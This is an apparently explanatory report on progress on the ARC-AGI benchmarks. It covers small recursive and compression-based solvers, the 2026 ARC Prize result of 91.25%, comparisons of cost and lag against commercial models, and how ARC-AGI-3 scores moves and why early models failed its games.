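Later designs kept the recursion. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes HRM's gains mainly to recurrence, the repeated use of the same weights. Its own recurrent network scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. A year after TRM, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reported 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

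### CompressARC: compression in place of search

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used no outside training data. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a gaming graphics card.

Like AlexNot, CompressARC follows the minimum description length principle, choosing the explanation that compresses a puzzle best. The goal is the shortest program that prints all the known grids and any grid in place of the unknown test output. A program that uses the puzzle's real rule should be short and would probably fill in the missing grid correctly.

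Finding the shortest program normally requires trying an enormous number of candidates. CompressARC keeps the outline of the program fixed. The program feeds random numbers into a network, the network outputs a probability for each colour in each cell, and a list of corrections repairs any errors. Only the numbers inside this outline can vary, and gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, can adjust them all gradually to shorten the program, so CompressARC doesn't have to test programs one by one.

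The length of the description has two parts, which training reduces together. One is the information that the random input must carry to specify this particular puzzle. The other is the corrections, which take −log₂ *p* bits for each cell, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct colour. A network that has learned nothing about the puzzle gives each of the ten colours a probability of 0.1, so it needs 3.3 bits per cell, or 332 bits for a 10-by-10 grid. If it has learned the rule and gives each correct colour a probability of 0.99, the whole grid takes about 1.5 bits. The test output adds nothing to the length, because there is no known grid to match.

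This count omits the network's own weights, which Liao and Gu treat as a fixed overhead. Even at one bit each, 76,000 weights would take up far more space than the known grids of a typical puzzle, which come to a few thousand bits. Compression is therefore a guide to good answers here, but it doesn't produce a program shorter than the puzzle.

Liao and Gu followed one puzzle through training. Light-blue lines divide its grid into nine boxes. The solver has to colour the middle box magenta, the box above it red, the one below blue, the one to the right green and the one to the left yellow, and leave the corners black. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the light-blue lines. By step 200 it was filling areas between the lines with blobs of colour. By step 350 it was putting the correct colour on each side, and the middle box was the last to become clear.

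As training went on, the random input lost information until only four of its 18 parts still carried any. Liao and Gu found that these four held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs one of the four also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer.

For comparison, Liao and Gu trained an ordinary image network on each puzzle's demonstrations alone, and it solved 0.75% of the same puzzles. Like Wind's 2020 search program, which solved 39% of them, CompressARC contains a lot of hand-built knowledge. Its layers can shift a grid by one cell, add up along a row or carry a value across the grid, and the network is built to treat all colours and orientations alike. Although CompressARC learns from only one puzzle at a time, Liao and Gu used hundreds of public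 training puzzles to help them design these layers.

### Small transformers from 44% to 76%

ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer could nearly match HRM, which suggested that recursion might be unnecessary, and other developers tried doing without it. Mithil Vakde trained a plain transformer with 28 million weights from scratch in two hours for about $2 and scored 27.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Vakde's post about it, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, puts the cost at 1/333 of TRM's. An improved version matched TRM's 44% after 90 minutes on one gaming graphics card, and the entire run cost 67 cents, according to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

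In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from image recognition. They placed each grid on a canvas and trained a standard image transformer to turn the input picture into the output picture. Their network, VARC, has 18 million weights and was trained from scratch, though its training data included examples generated by RE-ARC.

The strongest of these results came in September 2026 from the technology company Cognizant, which had been trying to train a network to score candidate answers for an evolutionary search. The scoring network did not work well, but the model built to supply the candidates did. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), this transformer has 75 million weights and solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles. Training and answering took a little over four hours in total on one H100. A vote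 among eight such models reached about 80%.

Cognizant's model reads a demonstration pair and the test input, then writes the output cell by cell, as a language model would. Each cell comes with its row, column and grid number, so the model does not have to work out the layout from a string of digits. Training it to predict the next four cells at once, instead of one, raised the score from about 70% to 76%. Simple checks then discard answers that break a pattern common to all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size. Finally, the model rates the remaining answers in several rotated and recoloured versions, much as the ARChitects' 2024 system did.

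The ARChitects solved 71.6% of the same public puzzles with a pretrained model about 100 times larger, so by 2026 a score like that did not require pretraining. But they scored 18 points lower on the private set, and Cognizant's 76% could also drop on hidden puzzles.

A faster version of Cognizant's model scored about 44% after 17 minutes of training and answering. A year earlier, TRM needed 288 hours on the same type of chip to reach the same score, about 1,000 times as long. This is some of the clearest evidence of algorithmic progress in the series of contests, because neither a bigger computer nor a larger body of general text can explain the speedup. Part of it might come from Cognizant's "ARC-related" training data, which may include more puzzles than TRM's set, and from the extra year developers had to tune their designs on the same 400 public puzzles.

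### Progress on one kind of puzzle

These models train on the evaluation puzzles, which critics call training on the test, but they use only the demonstrations, which every solver receives. ARC Prize found no leak of answers in HRM's procedure. Someone on the forum Hacker News compared Vakde's work to passing round copies of old exams. Vakde, posting as evilmathkid, answered that the method was to "Carry your textbook to the exam and then learn from scratch during the exam". This is a good reply for Vakde's model, because all of its training would fit into the contest's twelve hours on Kaggle's chips. It is a weaker reply for TRM, whose full training would not fit.

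The objection that the networks are specialised is harder to answer. HRM and TRM also solve Sudokus and mazes, but they have to be trained separately for each, and the design has to change too. The TRM version that was best at Sudoku solved none of the hard mazes.

Scores also fall steeply on the harder benchmark. These are the figures their developers reported, mostly for the public evaluation sets:

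| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 score divided by ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 5.0 |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% | 8.1 |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | 5.7 |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 3.4 |
| Vakde's second model | 44% | 7% | 6.3 |
| Cognizant's model | 76% | 17% | 4.5 |

Vahdati and colleagues found that scores typically fall by a factor of two to three between benchmark versions, so the small networks fall more than most. Large pretrained models have fallen even further. Chollet and colleagues list the ARChitects' 2024 system at 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised networks have improved on ARC-AGI-2, from HRM's 5.0% to about 22% for eight of Cognizant's models combined, but the pretrained open models of 2026 passed 50% under contest limits.

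Supporters reply that efficiency was the point of the benchmark. Chollet's definition of intelligence favours systems that need little experience, and a network trained on a thousand puzzles has had far less than one trained on much of the internet. Vakde calls learning from few samples the most important problem in AI. In 2025 the organisers gave first prize to TRM's paper and third prize to CompressARC's.

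This reply is right about experience but leaves out prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula also counts against a system. The developers supplied much of that knowledge through grid coordinates, colour symmetry, size checks and hand-designed layers. Some of it, such as a sense of space, is on Chollet's list of permitted knowledge, but the rest describes the puzzle format. The networks need little data partly because people who had studied the format built so much of this knowledge into them.

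A stricter test of efficiency is whether a network can solve a new puzzle without training on it. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that reads a puzzle's demonstrations as part of its input and answers in less than a second of chip time. It scored 29.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, compared with 44% for Vakde's model, which trained on the puzzles. It cost $0.0007 a puzzle, compared with $0.0017 for Vakde's model (67 cents for 400 puzzles). Vakde's figure covers all of the training, but the BDH-CQ figure omits training on a large collection of real and synthetic ARC-style puzzles.

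## The 2026 grand prize: an offline open-source system reaches 91%

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. The ARC-AGI-2 track had 3,543 teams, more than twice as many as in 2025. Four of them scored above 85% on the private set, a mark no contest entry had reached since ARC Prize set it in 2024. Yi-Chia Chen, an AI researcher who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, or 109.5 of the 120 tasks. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%.

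### Four entries above 85%

Simon Frieder, the mathematician who founded the Vienna nonprofit Fields Model Initiative, helped Chen build the system. According to the group's announcement, carried by FinanzNachrichten, the system is built on open-source AI. Chen and Frieder described the method in a preprint and published the code as ARC-Forge. The group also makes FM-Pochi-32B, an open language model that reached bronze-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the summer of 2026, but it presents that result as separate from the contest.

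Tufa Labs finished second, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results (Faisal, 2026). Chen and Tufa Labs also took the top two places in the contest for game-playing agents, with Tufa Labs first.

Accounts differ on what the 85% mark was worth. In an early version of its competition page, ARC Prize offered the grand prize for the top score, because it did not plan to use ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle again. Its current rules award the grand prize to the best write-up and the 85% bonus to the first eligible entry that earns it. Faisal reports that the four teams shared the bonus, and the prize money supports this. First place ($75,000), the grand prize ($275,000) and the whole bonus ($150,000) add up to $500,000, but Chen won only $442,500 in total. With a quarter of the bonus, the sum is $387,500, which leaves $55,000 for Chen's other awards.

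Chen probably did not pass the 85% threshold by luck. The standard error of a 91.25% score on 120 tasks is about 2.6 points, and a system with a true success rate of 85% would score at least this high only about one time in 35. Ordinary participants in the San Diego study scored far lower, solving 66% of the test grids they tried.

### What a reasoning model can do in twelve hours

By 2026 reasoning models could run on the contest's chips, and Nguyen and Trinh measured in detail what limits them there. Their best system scored 56.67% on the semi-private set, far below Chen's separate system, but any entry that relies on a reasoning model has to run within the limits of the same machine.

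The 240 hidden tasks contain about 340 test grids, so in twelve hours the four chips have roughly two minutes for each. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, generates about 490 tokens a second on the four chips together. That is 21 million tokens over the twelve hours, or 62,000 per test grid. One attempt by this model takes more than 50,000 tokens on average, so there is time for only one such attempt per grid.

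The model scores poorly without reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 1.5% in ARC Prize's test. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on 37,201 example grids to answer immediately and reached 2.08%.

Cutting the reasoning short is nearly as bad. When Nguyen and Trinh stopped the model at 64,000 tokens and made it answer, 14 of 168 answers were right, or 8%. When it finished by itself, between 42% and 86% were right, depending on the length. Part of that difference comes from the puzzles, since a model tends to run out of tokens on the hard ones. But the choice of limit still mattered a great deal:

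| Reasoning limit per attempt | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| 88,000 tokens, both attempts | 18.89% |
| 64,000 tokens, both attempts | 26.81% |
| 56,000 for the first attempt, 32,000 for the second | 44.03% |

With the longest limit, many test grids received no answer before time ran out. The last row also includes other improvements. The most important was to start a first attempt on every grid before starting a second attempt on any. Together with time-aware limits, this added about seven points.

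In Nguyen and Trinh's system, the model writes Python programs to check its answers. In one offline test, 37 programs reproduced every demonstration, and 27 of those (73%) gave the right test answer. The figure was 91% for Li and colleagues' programs on ARC-AGI-1, so rules that fit the demonstrations by coincidence seem to be a bigger problem on the harder puzzles. At first, the software asked for the program in a separate request, so the model had to reread its own long reasoning. This took almost two of the twelve hours, and the score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%. Asking for the program in the same request as the answer added only 4.5% to the tokens and raised the score.

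The 56.67% came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 125 billion weights, most of them in groups called experts, with 512 experts in each layer. For each token, a small router picks ten experts per layer, so the model uses only about 6 billion weights at a time and runs fast for its size. But all the weights must stay in the chips' memory, and each answer in progress takes up more memory as it gets longer. With all the experts loaded, the chips could work on about 19 answers at once. Nguyen and Trinh estimated that 160 of the test grids would get no answer at the long limits they wanted. The first serious run scored 25.00%.

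They made room by deleting experts. With a quarter of them gone, the model got 87 of 246 attempts right on public puzzles, against 78 for the complete model, so any loss was too small to detect. The choice of experts mattered more than expected. At 288 experts per layer, choosing them by how often ARC puzzles used each one gave 58 correct attempts. A list based on how much each expert contributed to the output gave 66, even though its maker had measured those contributions on coding work. Nguyen and Trinh did best by starting from the second list and replacing only the experts that ARC puzzles rarely used. The final version kept 296 experts per layer and worked on 56 answers at once.

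The score rose to 32.64% with the first deletions and to 44.17% with further ones. By then the pair had also fixed a fault that restarted any attempt lasting more than two hours. Laying out the puzzles more clearly, improving the order of attempts and keeping eight experts per layer for writing code raised the score to 53.33%. They then gave the model a tool for running its candidate program on the demonstrations up to twice, so that it could see which cells were wrong and revise the program. This added a refinement loop within the contest limits. Three runs with the tool scored 54.44%, 55.28% and 56.67%, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

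None of this explains the 91% score. Nguyen and Trinh also let their version of Qwen3.8-27B try each public test grid between 8 and 22 times with no time limit, and it found the right answer at least once for 99 of the 172 grids, or 58%. Even a perfect method of choosing among its answers would have solved only those 99. A system that solves 91% of similar puzzles must therefore solve many that this model never did. It could do this by using a stronger open model, training more on puzzles, or adapting the model to each task, as the winners of 2024 and 2025 did.

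### Where the 67 points came from

Nguyen and Trinh reran the 2025 winner and then improved on it, and their scores divide the distance between the two winning entries into steps:

| System | Test set | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 2025 entry | Private | 24.03% | |
| NVARC's released model, average of four runs | Semi-private | 28.96% | 4.9 |
| The same design with more training on real puzzles and better scheduling, average of five runs | Semi-private | 33.06% | 4.1 |
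| Open reasoning model with a rebuilt run, best result | Semi-private | 56.67% | 23.6 |
| Fields Model | Private | 91.25% | 34.6 |

The first gain comes mostly from a change of test set, not from progress. If these programs score a few points lower on the private tasks, as the 2025 results suggested, then the last gain understates progress by a few points, again because the test set changed.

Changes in contest hardware probably contributed nothing to the 2026 result. Kaggle had doubled the computing power for 2025 but seems to have left it unchanged for 2026. Nguyen and Trinh used four L4 chips for at most twelve hours, the same as the 2025 allowance. They were still waiting for their private scores in November 2026, which is consistent with their having submitted these runs to the 2026 contest.

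Synthetic data is harder to judge. It had been the most likely reason for NVARC's win, yet in Nguyen and Trinh's experiments more of it never helped. When they trained NVARC's model on 36,000 new puzzles from their own generator, its accuracy on further puzzles from that generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on real puzzles it went from 9 correct test grids out of 47 to 8. The model had learned patterns specific to that generator. A version of Qwen3.8-27B whose training set included 452 worked solutions from other models also did worse, scoring 29.03% against 44.03% for the version trained only on its own correct solutions, though the two training sets also differed in other ways. These experiments used particular generators and one research team's training methods, so Chen may still have found data that worked.

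Open models and the engineering around them are difficult to separate, because each was worth little alone. The four scores below come from two models, each run in a fairly plain way and in a carefully reworked way:

| | Plain run | Reworked run |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid-drawing model | 28.96% | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model | 26.81% | 44.03% |

Switching models first would have lost two points before the engineering added 17, while doing the engineering first would have added four points before the new model added 11. The total gain is 15 points in either order, so it makes little sense to credit all of it to the model or to the engineering. The reworked versions also had some extra training, which gave NVARC's model nearly three of its four points and made no measurable difference to Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy.

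Better open models, with the work needed to run them, account for roughly a third to two thirds of the 67 points. The low estimate is the 24 points between the improved NVARC and the 56.67% system. The high estimate is based on how well the open models of 2026 did without a contest's time limit. ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% in August. V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for releasing its models' weights, scored 72.9% in September, and an updated version reached 78.1% in October. A model that good would account for 45 points if it could run at full strength on the contest's chips. Chen added the rest through training, adaptation or search, which is at least 13 points if no entrant had a better starting model than DeepSeek's.

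Other results help put this estimate in context. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the live leaderboard. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 27.64% on that leaderboard, and the Tiny Recursive Model, then the best-known network trained from scratch, scored 6.67% in the version Trelis adapted for the contest. The new network gained 29 points over the Tiny Recursive Model in a year, so better methods, more puzzle data and a larger network can raise scores considerably without pretraining. But its score also suggests that these improvements alone could not have brought a system near 85%.

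Four teams also reached the 85% threshold within the same few months, when a year earlier no team had been within 60 points of it. Four separate breakthroughs in that time would be a strange coincidence, so the cause was more likely something all the teams could download. But Nguyen and Trinh could download it too, and they finished 28 points short of the threshold after 189 runs on the hidden tasks. Good open models probably made 85% possible, and skill or new ideas decided which teams reached it.

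### About four months behind the companies

ARC Prize tested commercial models on the semi-private tasks throughout the contest. These are the main results, with the contest's closing date for comparison:

| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 95.0% |
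| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% |
| 2 November | Fields Model, at the contest deadline | 91.25% (private set) |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% |

GPT-5.6 is the earliest model on ARC Prize's list to score higher than Chen's entry. It came 116 days before the 2 November submission deadline, so the open entry was a little under four months behind. The deadline is a better endpoint than the December announcement, which would add a month of waiting for results.

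The lag is only a rough estimate, even though the dates are exact. If Chen's entry would solve 88.7% of such puzzles, one standard error below its score, the model to compare it with is Claude Fable 5, and the lag grows to 146 days. If it would solve 93.8%, one standard error above, the first model clearly ahead of it is GPT-6, and the lag shrinks to 61 days. A fair range for the lag is two to five months. The 2025 entries all lost a few points between the semi-private and private tasks, and if that happened again, the true lag is towards the short end of that range.

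The gap in points between commercial and open systems has nearly closed. In December 2025 the best verified systems built on commercial models scored 54% and the best open entry scored 24%, a gap of 30 points. When the 2026 contest closed, GPT-6 was less than four points ahead of Chen, or four and a half tasks. The gap would have narrowed in any case because scores can't exceed 100%. The best commercial score rose by only four tasks between July and November, and with so few puzzles left to solve, the benchmark can hardly show whether the companies were still pulling ahead.

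Leakage is also less likely to have affected Chen's score than the listed providers' scores, because all of those providers have received the semi-private tasks, many of them several times.

### Twenty cents a task

In 2025, ARC Prize valued a run at about $50. At that rate, a 2026 entry cost at most about 20 cents a task to run, and the cost per solved task falls as the score rises. The table compares these costs with those of systems that used paid commercial or hosted models. One of them, the solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), reached 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 a task.

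| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* | 72.9% | $38.99 | $53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, hosted, no time limit | 42.4% | $0.45 | $1.06 |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best system | 56.67% | about $0.20 | $0.35 |
| Fields Model | 91.25% | about $0.20 | $0.22 |

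The rows for Qwen3.8-27B and for Nguyen and Trinh give some idea of how far hardware cost and list price differ. Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.03% for about 20 cents a task on the contest's chips, and 42.4% for 45 cents a task when bought by the token. That roughly twofold difference is small next to the differences of a hundredfold or more that separated open and commercial systems in 2025.

That larger difference has mostly gone, because commercial prices fell as well. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the model's July release, Alberto called its cost per task on the first two ARC benchmarks "negligible". Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 89.2% in September, costs $3.75 per million output tokens, so it would roughly match 20 cents a task if it needed no more than about 53,000 tokens per puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B used up to about 175,000 in ARC Prize's test, which would cost 66 cents at Gemini's price.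 Chen's entry was therefore probably cheaper to run than the commercial models with similar scores, perhaps by a factor of a few, compared with NVARC's 155-fold advantage over Poetiq.

Running costs also leave out most of what a team spends. At $50 each, Nguyen and Trinh's 189 runs on the hidden tasks would cost about $9,450, or $39 per hidden task, not counting training or offline tests on rented chips. But others can reuse the finished system for 20 cents a task, which is why the competition requires open code.

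### What the prize was meant to prove

When the contest opened in March 2026, ARC Prize said its goals were to get more AI researchers exploring new ideas, produce open-source progress towards artificial general intelligence, and speed up its discovery. The 85% target was a narrower test of whether anyone could solve most of these puzzles cheaply, offline and in public.

The result is conclusive on that narrower question, because four independent teams did it on hidden tasks with a single final run, and others can check the code. In July only OpenAI's customers could use a system this good at ARC-AGI-2, and they couldn't see how it worked. Anyone can now test what each part of Chen's system contributes, as Franzen and colleagues did with their own entry in 2024.

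Participation also grew in the paper track, where Faisal reports 708 submissions, compared with ARC Prize's counts of 90 in 2025 and 47 in 2024. These numbers don't show whether entrants were exploring new ideas. In December 2025, the foundation reasonably thought that reaching 85% at low cost would take new science. Eleven months later a system had passed that target, but by the estimate above, much of the gain came from open models that companies had built for other purposes, and that part required no new ideas from the contestants. The prize did reward the rest of the gain, but a score can't show whether it came from a new principle or from extensive, careful tuning.

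The Decoder raised a more general objection in November 2025, when commercial models first did well on ARC-AGI-2. It argued that once a target and a large prize exist, laboratories will combine computing power, synthetic data and search until they reach the target, and that this does not show that AI thinks like a person. The same article considered the benchmark a success because it had pushed developers towards reasoning and adaptation. Both points apply to the 2026 winners, who knew the format and the score to beat, and had more than a thousand public puzzles to practise on.

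The best evidence against a broad reading of ARC-AGI-2 scores is how poorly the same models do on ARC-AGI-3, which also relies on working out unstated rules, but in games that ordinary people can learn. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's updated model scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If solving ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles required a general ability to learn new rules efficiently, these models should have done better on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation seems to agree that there is little more to learn from the old format. It is retiring ARC-AGI-2 from its contests and, according to Faisal, plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for ideas nobody has had yet.

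## Commercial models on ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026, every commercial model scored below 1%. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. A model's score depends on how few moves it needs to win an unfamiliar game, compared with people playing it for the first time, and on what the test software lets it remember between moves. OpenAI and ARC Prize argued about the memory arrangement for much of the summer, and some models score 30 to 48 points higher under one arrangement than under the other.

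### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player makes a move and sees the resulting grid, sometimes after a short animation, and nothing changes until the next move. A game can offer up to seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a model's prompt contains little more than a statement that it is playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

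An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provides all the evidence about its rule from the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to gather the evidence by trying things, with each trial using a move, and also has to guess the goal. The designers therefore describe the games as a test of exploration and goal-setting as well as modelling and planning.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. Players again need only the innate ideas about objects, space and agents on Chollet's list, so the games contain no letters, digits or pictures of keys, and never use green to mean "go".

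The foundation set up a small studio to make the games and screened them automatically. The developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Another check simulated random play, which should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels can be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

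Ten members of the public then tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on this selection. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for the Kaggle contest. ARC-AGI-2 had more than a thousand public tasks, which contestants could train on. ARC-AGI-3's public games are easier than the hidden ones and deliberately different from them. ARC Prize leaves scores on the public games out of its official ranking. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

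### Counting moves

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For one level it is

level score = (*h* / *a*)², with *h* / *a* limited to 1.15,

where *a* is the number of moves the agent took and *h* is the human baseline. To find *h*, ARC Prize ranks the testers who finished the level by how many moves they used and takes the middle one, for instance the third of five. Only moves that the game receives count, so a model may think for as long as it likes before each one.

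Squaring the ratio makes waste expensive. If the baseline is 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and an agent that takes 100 gets 1%. An invented game with six levels shows how the parts add up:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
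| 4 | 30 | 25 | 132% | 4 | 5.29 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 5 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 12.0, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 21, gives a game score of 57.1%. The agent lost the most on the last level, which is worth 28.6 points, and very little through its clumsy play on the first. A further rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels finished, here 15/21 or 71.4%, so an agent cannot make up for missing levels by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so each of the 55 semi-private games is worth 1.8 points.

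To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. This cutoff would have stopped the agent in the table at move 50 of level 1, so the 1% score could not occur in practice. Any level a model finishes within the cutoff scores at least 4%, so a model that scores below 4% overall cannot have finished every level of every game.

The scoring was stricter at launch. In March the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and the ratio was capped at 1.0, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* moved the baseline to the middle finisher and raised the cap to 1.15. If the second-best player needed 10 moves and the middle one 14, an agent that took 20 would score 25% under the March rules and 49% under the April rules. The paper gives the new maximum for a level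 as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, so the maximum is 132%.

Matching the baseline is hard even after the change. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. A model can reach 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because a bonus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another.

### Eight months of scores

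The table gives the main scores on the 55 semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. (A harness is the software around a model that passes it each grid and carries out its moves.)

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | |
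| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

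The July figures and the dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the June score from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the standard-harness scores for October and November from Faisal.

The launch scores differ slightly between sources, though every model scored below 1% in both. The Decoder reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, and the April paper reports 0.50%. An easier baseline would explain that increase but not GPT-5.4's drop from 0.26% to 0.20%, so ARC Prize probably also reran or corrected some tests.

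Squaring also makes the later jumps in score look more sudden than the change in play, because halving the number of moves can quadruple a score. A model that finished every level with the same efficiency would score 7.8% if it needed about 3.6 times as many moves as the baseline, 30.2% at about 1.8 times, and 62.7% at about 1.26 times. These ratios are only an illustration, since the real runs mix unfinished levels with efficient ones.

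The rise was also uneven across companies. In late September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't list the harness used for each score, but even the largest gap in the table above, a factor of two, would not explain the 28-fold difference on ARC-AGI-3. The static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 did not measure whatever ability separated the two models.

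### Why 160 early runs failed

In the spring ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the analysts wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning at each step, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was noticing what a move did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the bucket by its fourth move and had seen the paint key work by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had to combine them.

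The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Breakout, because of slight visual resemblances. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout and spent its moves testing for a ball and a paddle.

Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory of the game. On ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleports the character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking each target until the run ended.

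According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 settled on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 never settled on one. In ar25, a game built around mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect but then moved between theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence for GPT-5.5 comes from a special test mode, because the model did not return its reasoning in the ordinary run that produced its official score.

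### Writing the game down as equations

Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record in July, to 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before, and according to The Decoder it played four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. While playing, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do. ARC Prize had little time before the release and tested only one reasoning setting, so the model might have scored higher at another.

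GPT-6 Astra did something similar in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

A game with a mirror shows why notation would help. If the mirror is at column *m*, the reflection of a piece at column *x* is at column 2*m* − *x*, so a piece at column 20 with a mirror at column 30 has its reflection at column 40. When a later level lets the player move the mirror, the equation still holds and only *m* changes. Opus 4.7 encountered a movable mirror on level 2 of ar25 and found out that it moved, but then went wrong by following imaginary rules about punching holes. An equation is also easy to keep in notes because it takes up only a few characters, while the grid it describes has 4,096 cells.

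The change in style fits the failures ARC Prize had catalogued in the spring, because a model that writes down a rule can check it against the result of its next move. The cause of the change is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI may have improved their models' general reasoning or trained them on many similar games, and the replays look the same either way.

With the provider adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. RHAE doesn't reflect the full margin because it gives no extra credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human baseline. An agent this efficient would probably also have scored well under the stricter March rules.

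### ARC Prize's case against harnesses

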